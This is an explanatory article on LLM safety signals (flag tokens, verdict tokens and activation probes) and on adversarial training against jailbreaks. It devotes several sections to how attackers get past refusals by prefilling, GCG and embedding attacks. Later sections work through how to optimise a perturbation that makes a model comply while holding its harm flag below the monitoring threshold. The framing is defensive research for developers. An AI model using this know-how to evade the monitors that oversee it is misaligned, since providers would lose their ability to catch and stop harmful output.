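# Adversarial training against attacks that suppress a safety signal

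## What is a safety signal, and why would an attacker suppress it?

A safety signal is an explicit output or internal reading that shows whether a language model is producing harmful content. Whoever runs the model for its users monitors the signal as the model writes and stops the reply if the signal goes off. An attacker who knows about the signal will therefore try to suppress it. One defense is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce a harmful answer without triggering the signal, then train the model to raise the signal on those inputs.

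### Refusals, and how attackers get past them

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product of single steps:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

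Here θ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and m for the length of the response. Each token depends on the ones before it, including those the model itself has written.

A model trained only to continue text will often answer harmful requests, so developers train it further on example refusals and human ratings of its replies until it reliably refuses them. This training acts mostly on the opening words of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and 96.1% of the replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the version without safety training to begin its replies with an apology and "I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, with no change to the model's weights.

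The trick also works in reverse. Prefilling means writing the first tokens of the model's reply, so that the model has to continue from them. When Qi and colleagues prefilled safety-trained models with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50%. Their explanation is that nobody writes training examples in which a refusal starts halfway through a harmful answer, and a model that always opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalised for what it would do after a different opening. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the same diagnosis, though its experiments use fairly small models of about eight billion parameters.

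A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request. People write some jailbreaks by hand and get others from a second language model. A third kind comes from numerical optimisation, which needs a target, and the shallowness of refusal training supplies a convenient one. The attacker seldom knows the exact harmful answer in advance, and any one answer would fit only one request, but compliant answers tend to open by agreeing. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, accordingly searched for inputs that make an affirmative reply likely. In symbols, the attacker looks for an altered prompt x̂ that makes the loss

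$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{jailbreak}} = -\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x})$$

as small as possible, where ŷ is the affirmative reply. Nothing in this objective concerns what happens after the opening. The attacker is counting on the model to continue as it began.

### Three forms of safety signal

A safety signal can still work when the model fails to refuse, because it flags the harmful text instead of replacing it. Researchers have put such signals in three places.

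A flag token appears inside the model's response. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Special Red Flag Tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) reserves one vocabulary token for this and trains the model to emit it wherever harmful content has begun or is about to begin. The provider's software removes the token before the user sees the response.

In Wang, Wang and colleagues' *STShield* (2025), the model adds a verdict token, "safe" or "harm", after its reply. If the token is "harm", the system discards the reply and sends a stock refusal. Because the token comes last, the verdict can reflect the whole reply, but a provider that relies on it has to hold the text back until the model finishes.

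A probe reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token on the way to a prediction. The simplest probe is a weighted sum:

$$s_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b)$$

where h_t holds the activations at token t, training sets w and b, and σ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the reading costs almost nothing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system at Anthropic in which a probe of this kind screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger second stage. Probes can be more elaborate. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained one with about 350,000 parameters and a running memory of earlier tokens. It caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in recorded agent sessions,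 where a second language model reading the same text caught 72.7%.

The model writes flag and verdict tokens itself, so teaching it to produce them means changing its weights. A probe can be trained without changing the model's weights, as Alfano and colleagues' probe was.

### Two tasks for the attacker

Against a model that only refuses, the attacker has one task, which is to obtain compliance. A signal adds a second. Suppose the provider blocks a reply as soon as the signal s_t reaches a threshold τ. The attack then succeeds only if

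$$\text{the model complies} \quad \text{and} \quad \max_t s_t < \tau$$

An attack must both make the model comply and keep the signal from firing. Otherwise, the model refuses or the signal leads the provider to block the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore counted either a refusal or a flag above the threshold as a successful defence when they tested the flag token.

Suppressing a safety signal while also eliciting a harmful answer may be harder than doing either alone, since a plainly harmful answer gives the signal more to detect. But most published jailbreaks don't show how much harder, because they were designed to get past refusal and aim only at an affirmative reply. A signal will look strong against attacks that never tried to suppress it. For example, when Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks on their model, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% once they counted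 everything the probe flagged as blocked, but a replay gives attackers no chance to change an attack after it is blocked.

A harder test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. When the defence is a safety signal, the natural adaptive attack is a signal-suppressing attack, optimised both to get an affirmative reply and to keep the signal from firing. A developer can run such attacks before anyone else does and train on them.

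### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The general recipe is older than chatbots and comes largely from work on image classifiers, where a change to the pixels too small to notice could make a network misread a picture. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the standard form, which for N training examples, numbered by i, amounts to:

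$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i \in T(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For an input x with correct output y, the inner step searches the set T(x) of changes the attacker may make for the change δ that gives the model f the highest loss L. The outer step then adjusts the weights θ so that the average loss over all N examples is low even after those worst-case changes. In practice, training alternates between searching for an attack with the weights fixed and updating the weights with the attack fixed. The search has to start afresh each time, or at least often, because the attack that was worst for the old weights may be harmless to the new ones.

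When adversarial training is used on image models, the inner step can look for any mistake. An attacker on a chatbot wants a particular kind of output, so for language models the inner step pushes the model towards a chosen harmful continuation.

In the outer step, the defender chooses what to put in the place of y. Output-level adversarial training uses a safe reply, usually a refusal. The defender can instead train for the signal to go off, without specifying the wording of the reply.

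### Searching among embeddings instead of words

The inner search takes the most compute. A suffix of 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible forms, and because tokens are discrete, the search can't improve one by adjusting it slightly. Search methods have to propose replacement tokens and run the model on each candidate. An attacker who needs one good input may be able to tolerate this, but a training loop constantly needs new ones.

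An embedding attack avoids the problem. The first thing a model does with a token is look up its embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it, and these numbers can move by any amount. The attack leaves the words alone and alters the numbers. The usual method is projected gradient descent:

1. Look up the embeddings of the harmful request and add a perturbation δ, small or zero to begin with.
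2. Run the model and compute the attacker's loss, for instance the jailbreak loss above.
3. Work backwards through the model to find how the loss changes with each number in δ (the gradient).
4. Move every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A common variant uses only the sign of the gradient, so that all steps are the same size.
5. Wherever the perturbation of a token has grown longer than a limit ε, shrink it back to length ε. This is the projection.
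6. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.

A handful of rounds is enough. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten in their 2024 work, and Wang and colleagues used eight for the verdict token. In the 2024 experiments, a larger limit ε made the model more robust but somewhat less useful.

The embedding version needs much less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that searches over tokens. Making one adversarial example took 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes through the model with R2D2, and ten of each with the embedding version. One training update took 3.2 seconds instead of 1,567.8, but R2D2's batches were four times the size, so the speedup per example is closer to 120 times than 490.

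A perturbed embedding generally corresponds to no word in the vocabulary, so nobody can type it into a chat window. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, found that rounding the embeddings to the nearest real tokens does not produce a working attack. Training on embeddings therefore relies on transfer, meaning robustness to attacks that differ from those used in training. Two results give some support for transfer where the correction is a refusal, though neither involves a safety signal. Xhonneux and colleagues found that their models resisted text attacks better, and Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, proved a related guarantee for a much simplified model that does linear regression.

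### Who can see and change what

How much protection a signal gives depends on what the attacker can access. A black-box user, who can only send and receive text, cannot see the signal but can notice being blocked, try again, and learn a little from each attempt. They can also reuse inputs that someone else optimised on an open model. Zou and colleagues showed that such inputs worked on several commercial systems of the time.

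Some services also let users prefill the model's reply, which researchers often call gray-box access. This is becoming rarer on hosted models. Anthropic's Claude allowed it in 2024, but Claude 4.6 and later models do not, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from a maker of agent software. Prefilling skips the refusal, but the provider can still check for the signal by scoring the prefilled tokens like any others.

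Anyone who holds the model's weights (the white-box setting) can prefill at will, compute gradients and run embedding attacks. Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attacks succeeded on every model they tried and took just over a second each on average, while the text attacks they compared took between about 3.5 and 37 minutes. The developer who trains the defence also holds the weights, so the inner step of adversarial training can use an attack that no ordinary user could mount.

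A safety signal stops harm only where the provider reads it and can cut off the output, so it does not protect against an attacker who holds the weights. Hosted services routinely cut off output this way. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes replies that end early, with "refusal" as the stated reason, when a classifier intervenes. Someone running the model on their own hardware can delete the flag token, stop generation before the verdict, or never load the probe. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) make the same point about input and output filters in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. Refusal behavior is part of the weights, so a downloaded model keeps it, but it gives little protection. All 50 of the open-weight models they examined gave harmful answers to some form of prefilling.

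### Thresholds and error rates

The threshold is the signal strength above which the provider treats a response as harmful. For two of their three models, Xhonneux and colleagues set it at a flag-token probability of only 0.001, so the provider can act even if the model never emits the token.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that set off the signal. A rate of 5% would interrupt 50,000 of every million harmless conversations, and a rate of 0.05% would interrupt 500. Both figures appear in the probe literature, but they refer to different kinds of input. Alfano and colleagues allowed their probe to flag up to 5% of a set of deliberately difficult harmless sessions. Cunningham and colleagues report that their full system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, most of which is presumably far from borderline.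 A detection rate means very little without the false positive rate, because a signal that is always on detects every attack.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets past the defence. With a signal in place, that should mean the model complied and the signal stayed below the threshold. Papers count successes differently, so their rates can rarely be compared directly. Qi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge whether the output was harmful. One of the two measures in *STShield* counts any reply that lacks a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if the answer is useless. Schwinn and colleagues checked each attack at 20 points during its optimisation and counted it as successful if it worked at any of them.

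## How is a model taught to flag its own harmful output?

Refusal training replaces a harmful answer with a refusal, which changes nearly every word of the reply. Xhonneux and colleagues think changes this large are often brittle and worsen performance on ordinary tasks. Training with their flag token doesn't change the wording of the reply. The basic method uses only harmful answers, ordinary conversations and a frozen copy of the original model, with no attacks. An extension builds on the same losses to train against attacks on the flag.

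### The three parts of the loss

Take a harmful request u with a harmful answer v, and let R be the flag token. For each training example, the training program picks a position i in the answer and inserts the flag there. The first part of the loss is a cross-entropy on the flag:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flag}} = -\sum_{k=k_0}^{i} \log p_\theta(R \mid u, v_{<k})$$

Here v with the subscript <k is the part of the answer before position k, and k₀ is the earliest position included in the sum. Each term is small when the model gives the flag a high probability at position k and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. It is about 0.7 at a probability of one half and 6.9 at one in a thousand. Because the sum runs over every position from k₀ to i, training raises the flag's probability at all of them rather than at a single correct place.

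Computing this sum takes only one pass through the model. The model's causal mask keeps each position from drawing on later tokens, so one pass over the answer gives the flag's probability at every position as if the text ended there. The flag appears only at position i, and none of the earlier predictions depend on it.

The second part compares the model being trained with the frozen copy, or reference model, on the text after the flag. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

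$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{after}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(v_{\ge i} \mid u, v_{<i}, R),\; p_{\text{ref}}(v_{\ge i} \mid u, v_{<i})\big)$$

The trained model receives the answer with the flag, and the reference model receives the same answer without it. If training reduces the difference between their predictions to zero, the flag has no effect on what the trained model writes next.

The model is trained to continue a harmful answer after flagging it because the provider's software is responsible for stopping the answer, and the flag only has to signal when to stop. If the flag appears by mistake in a harmless reply and the provider lets the reply continue, the user gets roughly what the original model would have written. The term also keeps the flag from interfering with any refusal training the model already has.

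The third part applies the same comparison to an ordinary conversation, with prompt x and reply y:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x),\; p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This part of the loss preserves the model's everyday behaviour, and it is the only part that teaches the model when *not* to flag. The reference model was not trained to produce the flag, so any probability the trained model gives the flag in a harmless conversation moves its output distribution away from the reference model's, which this part of the loss penalises.

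The total is a weighted sum, and Xhonneux and colleagues used the same weights for all three of their models:

$$\mathcal{L} = 8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{after}} + 3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flag}}$$

The loss terms have different natural sizes, so their weights are a poor guide to which one matters most in practice. A model could minimise the flag term by flagging everything if there were no benign term. The flag term is needed because a model that never flagged anything would satisfy the other two.

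Instead of changing all the weights, the training fits a LoRA module (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix W, the module stores two thin matrices A and B, and the model computes with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where r, the rank, limits how complicated the change can be and α sets its scale. With a rank of 128 and an α of 64, the product BA enters at half strength. A module of this kind is a separate file that the provider can add to a model or take away, which becomes important when an attacker has retrained the model underneath it. All the training ran on a single GPU, and the team thought that better tuning of the many settings would probably improve the results.

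### Where in the answer the flag goes

The simplest design would put the flag at a fixed place, such as the first token of the reply. At that point the model has written nothing, so it can only judge the request. An attacker could also bypass the flag by prefilling the reply, just as prefilling can bypass a refusal.

Red flag training therefore draws the position i at random, from a geometric distribution. In such a distribution each position is less likely than the one before it by a constant factor. If the count starts at k₀ and q is a number between 0 and 1,

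$$P(i = k) = q\,(1-q)^{\,k-k_0}$$

Position k contributes to the flag term when the draw lands on k or later, which has probability (1−q)^(k−k₀). If the terms are summed, the pressure to flag is strongest at the first position that counts and fades gradually after it, without a cutoff. The provider wants the flag early, before much harmful text exists, but the model must also be able to raise it late, in case a reply turns harmful halfway through or someone else wrote its opening.

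The starting position k₀ is the minimum offset. Xhonneux and colleagues set it at 16 tokens, or about a dozen English words, for Llama 3.2 3B and the Mistral model, and at zero for Phi-3.5. The model may still refuse a harmful request, which leaves nothing to flag, so the offset provides the start of the answer as evidence before the model is trained to flag it. If a provider shows text to the user as the model writes it, a dozen words may appear before the earliest position at which the model learned to flag, though in most harmful answers those words reveal little.

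### From a probability to a decision

The provider acts on the flag's probability, not the flag itself, so the threshold can be very low. It was 0.001 for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5, and 0.01 for Mistral.

Probabilities this small are usable only if the probability on harmless text is even smaller. The probability on harmless text differs between models, so each model needs its own calibration. Long replies make calibration harder because they have more steps at which the probability can cross the threshold by accident. If one harmless step in 10,000 crossed the threshold, independently of the others, a 500-token reply would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Real steps are not independent, but a threshold chosen on short replies could still be too low for long ones.

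A logit bias has much the same effect as a threshold, but it is applied inside the sampling software. Logits are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, and adding a constant b to the flag's logit multiplies the flag's odds by e to the power b. Raising a probability of 0.001 to 0.5 requires a bias of ln 999, or about 6.9, and raising 0.01 to 0.5 requires about 4.6. With such a bias, software that always picks the most likely token will write the flag whenever its original probability exceeds the threshold. A bias is useful when the serving software accepts one but doesn't report the probability of every token. Either method lets the provider adjust the flag's sensitivity without retraining the model.

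### Results on attacks that ignore the flag

The harmful training data came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. Xhonneux and colleagues kept 159 prompts for testing and paired each of the training prompts with 32 different harmful continuations. The variety matters because the flag has to respond to harmful content in general rather than to the wording of particular answers. Still, all the examples of harmful content come from this one collection, and the team lists the method's dependence on the data as a limitation.

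They tested four attacks that need no access to the flag. The two simple ones were prefilling, which starts the reply with a compliant opening, and sampling, which draws replies until one complies and works because software picks tokens with some randomness. The third, GCG, is the search over prompt tokens that Zou and colleagues introduced. In the fourth, PAIR, a second language model reads the target's replies and rewrites the request over several rounds.

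The defence was close to perfect against prefilling and sampling on all three models. Refusals also count as successful defences, but the same models had lower success rates before flag training, which shows that the flag was catching replies in which the model had complied. The models stayed almost as useful as before, according to a language model that judged whether each reply looked like the start of a reasonable answer.

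The flag helped only somewhat against GCG. One likely reason is that GCG adds a string of odd tokens to the prompt that appears nowhere in the training data, whereas prefilling and sampling produce the same pattern as the training examples, a plain harmful request followed by a harmful answer. The odd tokens can disturb how the model processes everything that follows, including whatever it uses to decide on the flag, even though GCG does not target the flag.

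The room for improvement also depended on the model. The first version of the work left out GCG because attacks of that type failed to break base models such as Llama 3.2 3B at all.

### Attackers who hold the weights

The first version included two attacks that require the model's weights. In one of them, refusal ablation, the attacker finds a direction in the model's activations that is tied to refusing and removes it, so that the model loses most of its ability to refuse. If the flag depended on the same direction, it should disappear too. On Llama 3.2 3B, the model complied but the flag still went off. On Mistral and Phi-3.5, the attack succeeded. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that this may come from the attack's many settings or from differences in how the base models had been made safe. Because the flag survived on only one of three models, the results are weak evidence that flagging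 and refusing are separate inside models in general.

The other was an embedding attack. The results on Llama 3.2 3B were hard to interpret because the attacked model seldom wrote coherent text, and an incoherent answer is not a real success for the attacker or a real test of the flag. On Mistral, the attack extracted coherent harmful answers and got past the defence. The team concluded that such attacks bypass the link between harmful text and the flag.

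These embedding attacks were optimised only to produce an affirmative reply, not to suppress the flag, so the flag's failure on Mistral was a side effect. An attack also optimised against the flag would have been at least as dangerous. The flag survived refusal ablation on Llama, but that is weak evidence of how it would have fared against such an attack.

Xhonneux and colleagues treat both attacks as a worst-case check, because an attacker who holds the weights can ignore the flag. That is fair for real deployments, but the embedding attack on Mistral is still useful to developers. It shows that the model can write harmful text without flagging it, a gap that training could try to close.

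### Longer conversations and other languages

The training conversations were short and single-turn. To test whether the flag would weaken in longer ones, Xhonneux and colleagues took 50 harmless chats of varying length from the public dataset UltraChat and ended each with a harmful request, drawn from 50 prompts in their test set. They recorded the flag's probability throughout the reply, both when the model answered freely and when they prefilled a compliant opening. They saw no decline as the conversations got longer. The longest approached 2,000 tokens, only a few pages of text, so the result covers ordinary chats but not long documents or agents that work for hours.

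The flag is part of the model's vocabulary, and the team argue that it can therefore draw on whatever the model already knows. One of their examples is that flagging carried over to languages that a model does not formally support, such as Japanese for Llama 3. A separate classifier with a narrower training set might well miss harmful text in those languages.

The other example uses in-context learning, in which the model picks up a pattern from its prompt with no change to its weights. When the prompt showed the model how to reflect on its answer after producing the flag, the model began to do so. It could then turn away from a harmful continuation, or correct itself when the flag was a false alarm. The prompt had this effect even though the second loss term had trained the model to continue as though the flag were absent. An attacker who controls part of the prompt might use the same method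 to get the model to treat its flags as false alarms. This won't work if the provider cuts off the reply as soon as the flag's probability passes the threshold, because the model then has no chance to reflect.

### Restoring the flag after harmful fine-tuning

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples. A customer who uploads harmful question-and-answer pairs can train away the model's refusals, and may train away the flag too. Because the provider still controls the weights, it can add the LoRA module with the flag training after the customer's fine-tuning finishes, which it could not do with a downloaded model.

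Xhonneux and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.2 3B and reported the result as an ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful replies caught against the false positive rate as the flagging threshold varies. A good signal catches most harmful replies while flagging few harmless ones. The module could still flag harmful answers on the retrained model, though some trade-off remained between missed harmful replies and false positives. The provider can choose a point on the curve to suit the service, with a stricter setting for a chemistry assistant than for a recipe site.

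In the fine-tuning experiment, a version that always placed the flag at the same position had a much worse curve than the one that varied it, and adding its module several times over did not help. The two versions did equally well on most of the other attacks, and the fixed-position version was only marginally worse on the embedding attacks, so the evidence for varying the position comes mostly from the fine-tuning experiment. Fine-tuning on harmful data changes how replies begin, which may explain the gap because a flag tied to one position has little chance of appearing elsewhere, but the experiment does not isolate that as the cause.

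A module trained to refuse under embedding attacks also restored a good deal of robustness. But a refusal has no threshold to adjust, so that module gives a single point instead of a curve. Combining the two modules worked well, and the flag's threshold could still be adjusted.

The provider also has to keep what honest customers paid for. The team fine-tuned the model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems in words, and measured its accuracy at each stage:

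| Model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 24.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 61.0% |
| With the flag module added once | 62.2% |
| With the flag module added twice | 59.4% |

Adding the module once did not lower the score on this arithmetic test, and adding it twice lowered the score by less than two percentage points. Arithmetic is very different from harmful content, so the test gives little evidence about the effect on customers whose legitimate data resembles harmful content, such as a hospital with notes on overdoses.

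### Refusal tokens and explicit safety signals

The idea of giving a model a special token for safety behaviour is slightly older. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) used two such tokens to control how often a model refuses. Different users want different refusal rates, which usually meant training several models on different proportions of refusals. *Refusal Tokens* instead trained a single model on data with a "refuse" token in front of every refusal and a "respond" token in front of every other reply. The model then generates one of the two tokens before the rest of its reply, and the provider can make refusals more or less frequent by raising or lowering the probability of the "refuse" token.

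They also tried five separate tokens, each for a different reason to refuse. Besides harm, these reasons include badly posed questions and questions about events after the model's training data ends. With separate tokens, a provider could make the model stricter about illegal acts without making it more reluctant to answer vague questions.

A refusal token indicates whether the model is about to refuse or respond, whereas a red flag marks harmful content in the text. If a jailbreak gets the model to comply, "respond" is the correct token, so it gives no warning that the reply is harmful. *Refusal Tokens* also notes that a "refuse" token makes a refusal very likely but does not guarantee one, so another language model had to judge the actual refusal rates. Because the token comes first, an attacker who can prefill the reply can also choose the token. These limitations do not count against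 the method for its intended purpose, which was calibration rather than defence against attacks.

Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, have an aim closer to that of the red flag. They start from the same shallowness of refusal training, which they attribute to developers expecting a model to learn how to tell harmful requests from harmless ones simply by learning to refuse. Any safety signal the model learns this way is diluted by competition with its other objectives, such as being helpful. A common remedy is data augmentation, in which the developer adds harder examples to the training set in the hope of strengthening the signal.

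Li and Kim make the signal explicit instead. They train the model to classify text as safe or unsafe as a separate task, and use the result to steer how the model attends to earlier text and picks its next tokens. The model can repeat the classification during the reply, covering both the request and what it has written so far, which adds less than 20% to the computation. Unlike the red flag, this signal directly steers the reply towards a refusal, so no external monitoring software is needed.

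Li and Kim report that their method worked better than training on augmented data and made Mistral-7B-Instruct safer than Llama-2-7B-Chat. Llama 2's chat models had a reputation for refusing too readily, so this is a considerable change for a Mistral model.

Li and Kim set out to resist plain harmful requests, added prefixes and suffixes, prefilling, role play, nested scenarios, persuasion, inputs optimised by gradients or genetic search, and changes to the decoding settings. These are all ways of getting a harmful reply, but the list does not include an adaptive attack that also pushes the model's own classification towards "safe". A gradient search could add that goal as one more term in its loss. An attack that held the classification at "safe" would remove the signal that steers the reply towards a refusal, and success against the listed attacks does not show how hard such an attack would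 be to carry out.

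## How are attacks that suppress the flag built and trained on?

In the October 2025 version of their red flag paper, Xhonneux and colleagues optimise perturbations that suppress the flag and encourage an affirmative reply, then train the model on the perturbed inputs. They present this as a way to improve their results further.

The July 2025 version described needing no attacks during training as an advantage of the method. Its abstract claimed that the flag was about as robust as adversarial training. The evidence for this claim came from attacks that ignore the flag, so it shows little about robustness to an attacker who tries to suppress it. Training against that attacker requires examples of harmful text that does not trigger the flag.

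### The joint objective

As before, u is a harmful request, v a harmful answer to it and R the flag token. Let ŷ be the affirmative opening of v, and let δ be the perturbation that the attack adds to the embeddings of u. At position k of the answer, the model gives the flag the probability

$$r_k(\delta) = p_\theta(R \mid u+\delta,\, v_{<k})$$

In its general form, a joint attack searches for the δ that minimises

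$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\delta) = -\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid u+\delta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{k \in K} S\big(r_k(\delta)\big)$$

while the perturbation of each token stays within the limit ε. The first term is the jailbreak loss. S is a penalty that grows with the flag's probability, K is the set of positions it covers, and the weight λ sets how much suppression counts against compliance.

An attack works only if the model complies and the flag is below the threshold. A search that minimizes a sum of terms for these two goals can reach a low total by doing very well on one and badly on the other. S, λ and K determine how often an attack with a low total works.

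The suppression term takes little compute, because the pass that scores the opening also gives the flag's probability at every position it covers. The main extra compute comes from running the pass beyond the opening if K includes later positions.

The attack changes only the request, so the answer still consists of ordinary tokens. Attacks on probes can work the same way, using probe scores instead of the flag's probability. For example, the attack in *Training against the monitor* perturbs the embeddings of the user's prompt against six frozen probes.

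With a flag token, progress on either goal helps slightly with the other, because the flag competes for probability with the tokens of the opening. If the attack raises the next token of the opening to a probability of 0.95, the flag can have at most 0.05 at that position. But to push the flag below a threshold of 0.001 in this way alone, the attack would have to raise that token above 0.999. This effect also stops once the opening is over.

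### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the provider's threshold is 0.01, λ is 1, and S is −log(1 − r). To keep the sums short, K contains only the first position after the opening.

An attack optimised for the reply alone raises the probability of the opening to 0.70. The flag's probability is 0.40, so the joint loss is

$$-\ln 0.70 - \ln(1 - 0.40) = 0.36 + 0.51 = 0.87$$

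The provider blocks this attack easily, since the flag is at forty times the threshold.

A joint attack accepts a less likely opening, at 0.55, and brings the flag down to 0.004. Its loss is

$$-\ln 0.55 - \ln(1 - 0.004) = 0.598 + 0.004 = 0.60$$

This attack passes, and the lower probability of the opening may not disadvantage the attacker. If the whole opening has a probability of 0.55, each of its tokens has a probability of at least 0.55, so software that always picks the most likely token will write all of it.

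The developer now trains the model to raise the flag on the perturbed request. The flag loss at this position is −ln 0.004 = 5.52 for the joint attack and −ln 0.40 = 0.92 for the attack on the reply alone. The two examples differ less in how strongly they affect the weights than in their losses, because the gradient of the loss at the flag's logit has size 1 − r, where r is the flag's probability. That size is 0.996 and 0.60, respectively.

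More importantly, the attack on the reply alone leaves the flag above the threshold. The provider would have stopped it anyway, so training on it mostly improves a case that was already safe. The joint attack exposes a harmful answer that the provider would have missed because the flag is below the threshold. To catch that answer, the flag needs to rise only by a factor of 2.5, from 0.004 to 0.01.

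### Three forms of the suppression term

S can take several forms, and the differences show up once the flag is already fairly unlikely:

$$S_{\log} = \log r \qquad S_{\text{comp}} = -\log(1-r) \qquad S_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\; \log r - \log \tau)$$

The log form is the developer's own flag loss with the sign reversed, and it has no minimum. Cutting the flag's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does each further division by ten, although the flag is already suppressed and the attacker gains nothing. The search may lower the loss this way with an attack that no longer gets the affirmative reply.

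The complement form, which the worked example used, is the cross-entropy for the event that the flag does not appear. It can't fall below zero, but its gradient with respect to the flag's logit has size r, the flag's probability, and so shrinks as the flag becomes unlikely. Lowering r from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the loss by only 0.009, which is no more than the search gains by raising the probability of the opening from 0.55 to 0.555. With thresholds as low as those Xhonneux and colleagues use, the gradient is already very small before r reaches the threshold.

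The hinge compares the flag with the threshold τ. Its gradient is as large as the log form's above τ and exactly zero below it, so the rest of the search can then work on compliance. The hinge has to use logarithms because the gradient of a hinge on the plain probability, max(0, r − τ), fades in much the same way as the complement form's.

Two more invented attacks make the contrast plainer. One leaves the flag slightly above the threshold, and the other silences it almost completely but seldom gets the model to comply. The last three columns give the joint loss under each form, still with a weight of 1 and a threshold of 0.01:

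| Invented attack | Opening | Flag | Outcome | Log | Complement | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 0.70 | 0.40 | Provider blocks it | −0.56 | 0.87 | 4.05 |
| Joint | 0.55 | 0.004 | Gets through | −4.92 | 0.60 | **0.60** |
| Nearly quiet | 0.60 | 0.03 | Provider blocks it | −3.00 | **0.54** | 1.61 |
| Silent, rarely complies | 0.05 | 0.00001 | Mostly fails | **−8.52** | 3.00 | 3.00 |

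Each form gives its lowest loss to a different attack, and only the hinge's lowest-loss attack gets through reliably. The comparison favors the hinge because both use the same threshold. An outside attacker would usually have to guess that threshold, but the developer knows it and can aim somewhat lower, say at a tenth of it, so that the search does not stop with the flag barely below the threshold.

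Minimising the log-probability of the flag does no harm when the attack doesn't also have to make a model comply. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) trains a small classifier to decide from a text's numerical features whether it contains a malicious instruction. The inner step starts from a random point near the true features, takes one signed gradient step that raises the loss on the "malicious" label, and clips the result to the permitted range, 25% of the average feature size. Raising this loss is the same as lowering the log-probability of the label, but a single clipped step can't drive that log-probability towards minus infinity. The altered example keeps its malicious label. However, nothing in the loss ensures that the altered features could belong to a text that still does what the attacker wants. In a joint attack on a language model, the affirmative-reply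 term at least partly ensures this.

### How much weight to give suppression

The right weight λ depends on the form of the penalty. With the complement form, the joint attack in the table has the lowest loss of the four only if λ is above about 3.3 (and below about 600). With the log form, λ has to be between about 0.05 and 0.4, because above that range the attack that rarely complies has the lowest loss. With the hinge, any λ above about 0.08 works. These limits come from invented numbers, but the reason behind them is general: a penalty that drops to zero at the threshold can't outweigh compliance once the flag stops firing.

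A hinge can still carry too much weight early in the search. While the flag is above the threshold, a large λ directs nearly every step towards suppressing it. If the search has only ten rounds, too few may then remain to recover the affirmative reply.

Small weights are riskier when the search uses only the sign of the gradient, because each number in δ then moves in a direction set by the sum of the two terms' gradients. Where those gradients have opposite signs, the weaker term has no effect on that number, however often the search repeats the step. A penalty that has faded to a hundredth of the strength of the reply term therefore affects only the few numbers for which the reply term's gradient is close to zero.

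The right weight also depends on whether the penalty is summed or averaged over positions. If it is a sum over 50 positions, doubling the length of the answer roughly doubles the penalty's influence. Averaging avoids this but has a drawback, which the next part explains. Another option is to adjust λ during the search, raising it while the flag is above the threshold and lowering it when the flag is below. This treats λ as a Lagrange multiplier, the standard way to minimise one quantity while keeping another under a limit, but it usually needs more rounds than a fixed weight.

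### Which positions the attack covers

The provider blocks a reply if the flag's probability crosses the threshold at any position, so the attacker needs to keep the *highest* probability below the threshold. A low average is not enough. For example, if the probability is 0.1 at one position and almost zero at 49 others, the average is about 0.002, which is below a threshold of 0.01, but the provider still blocks the reply.

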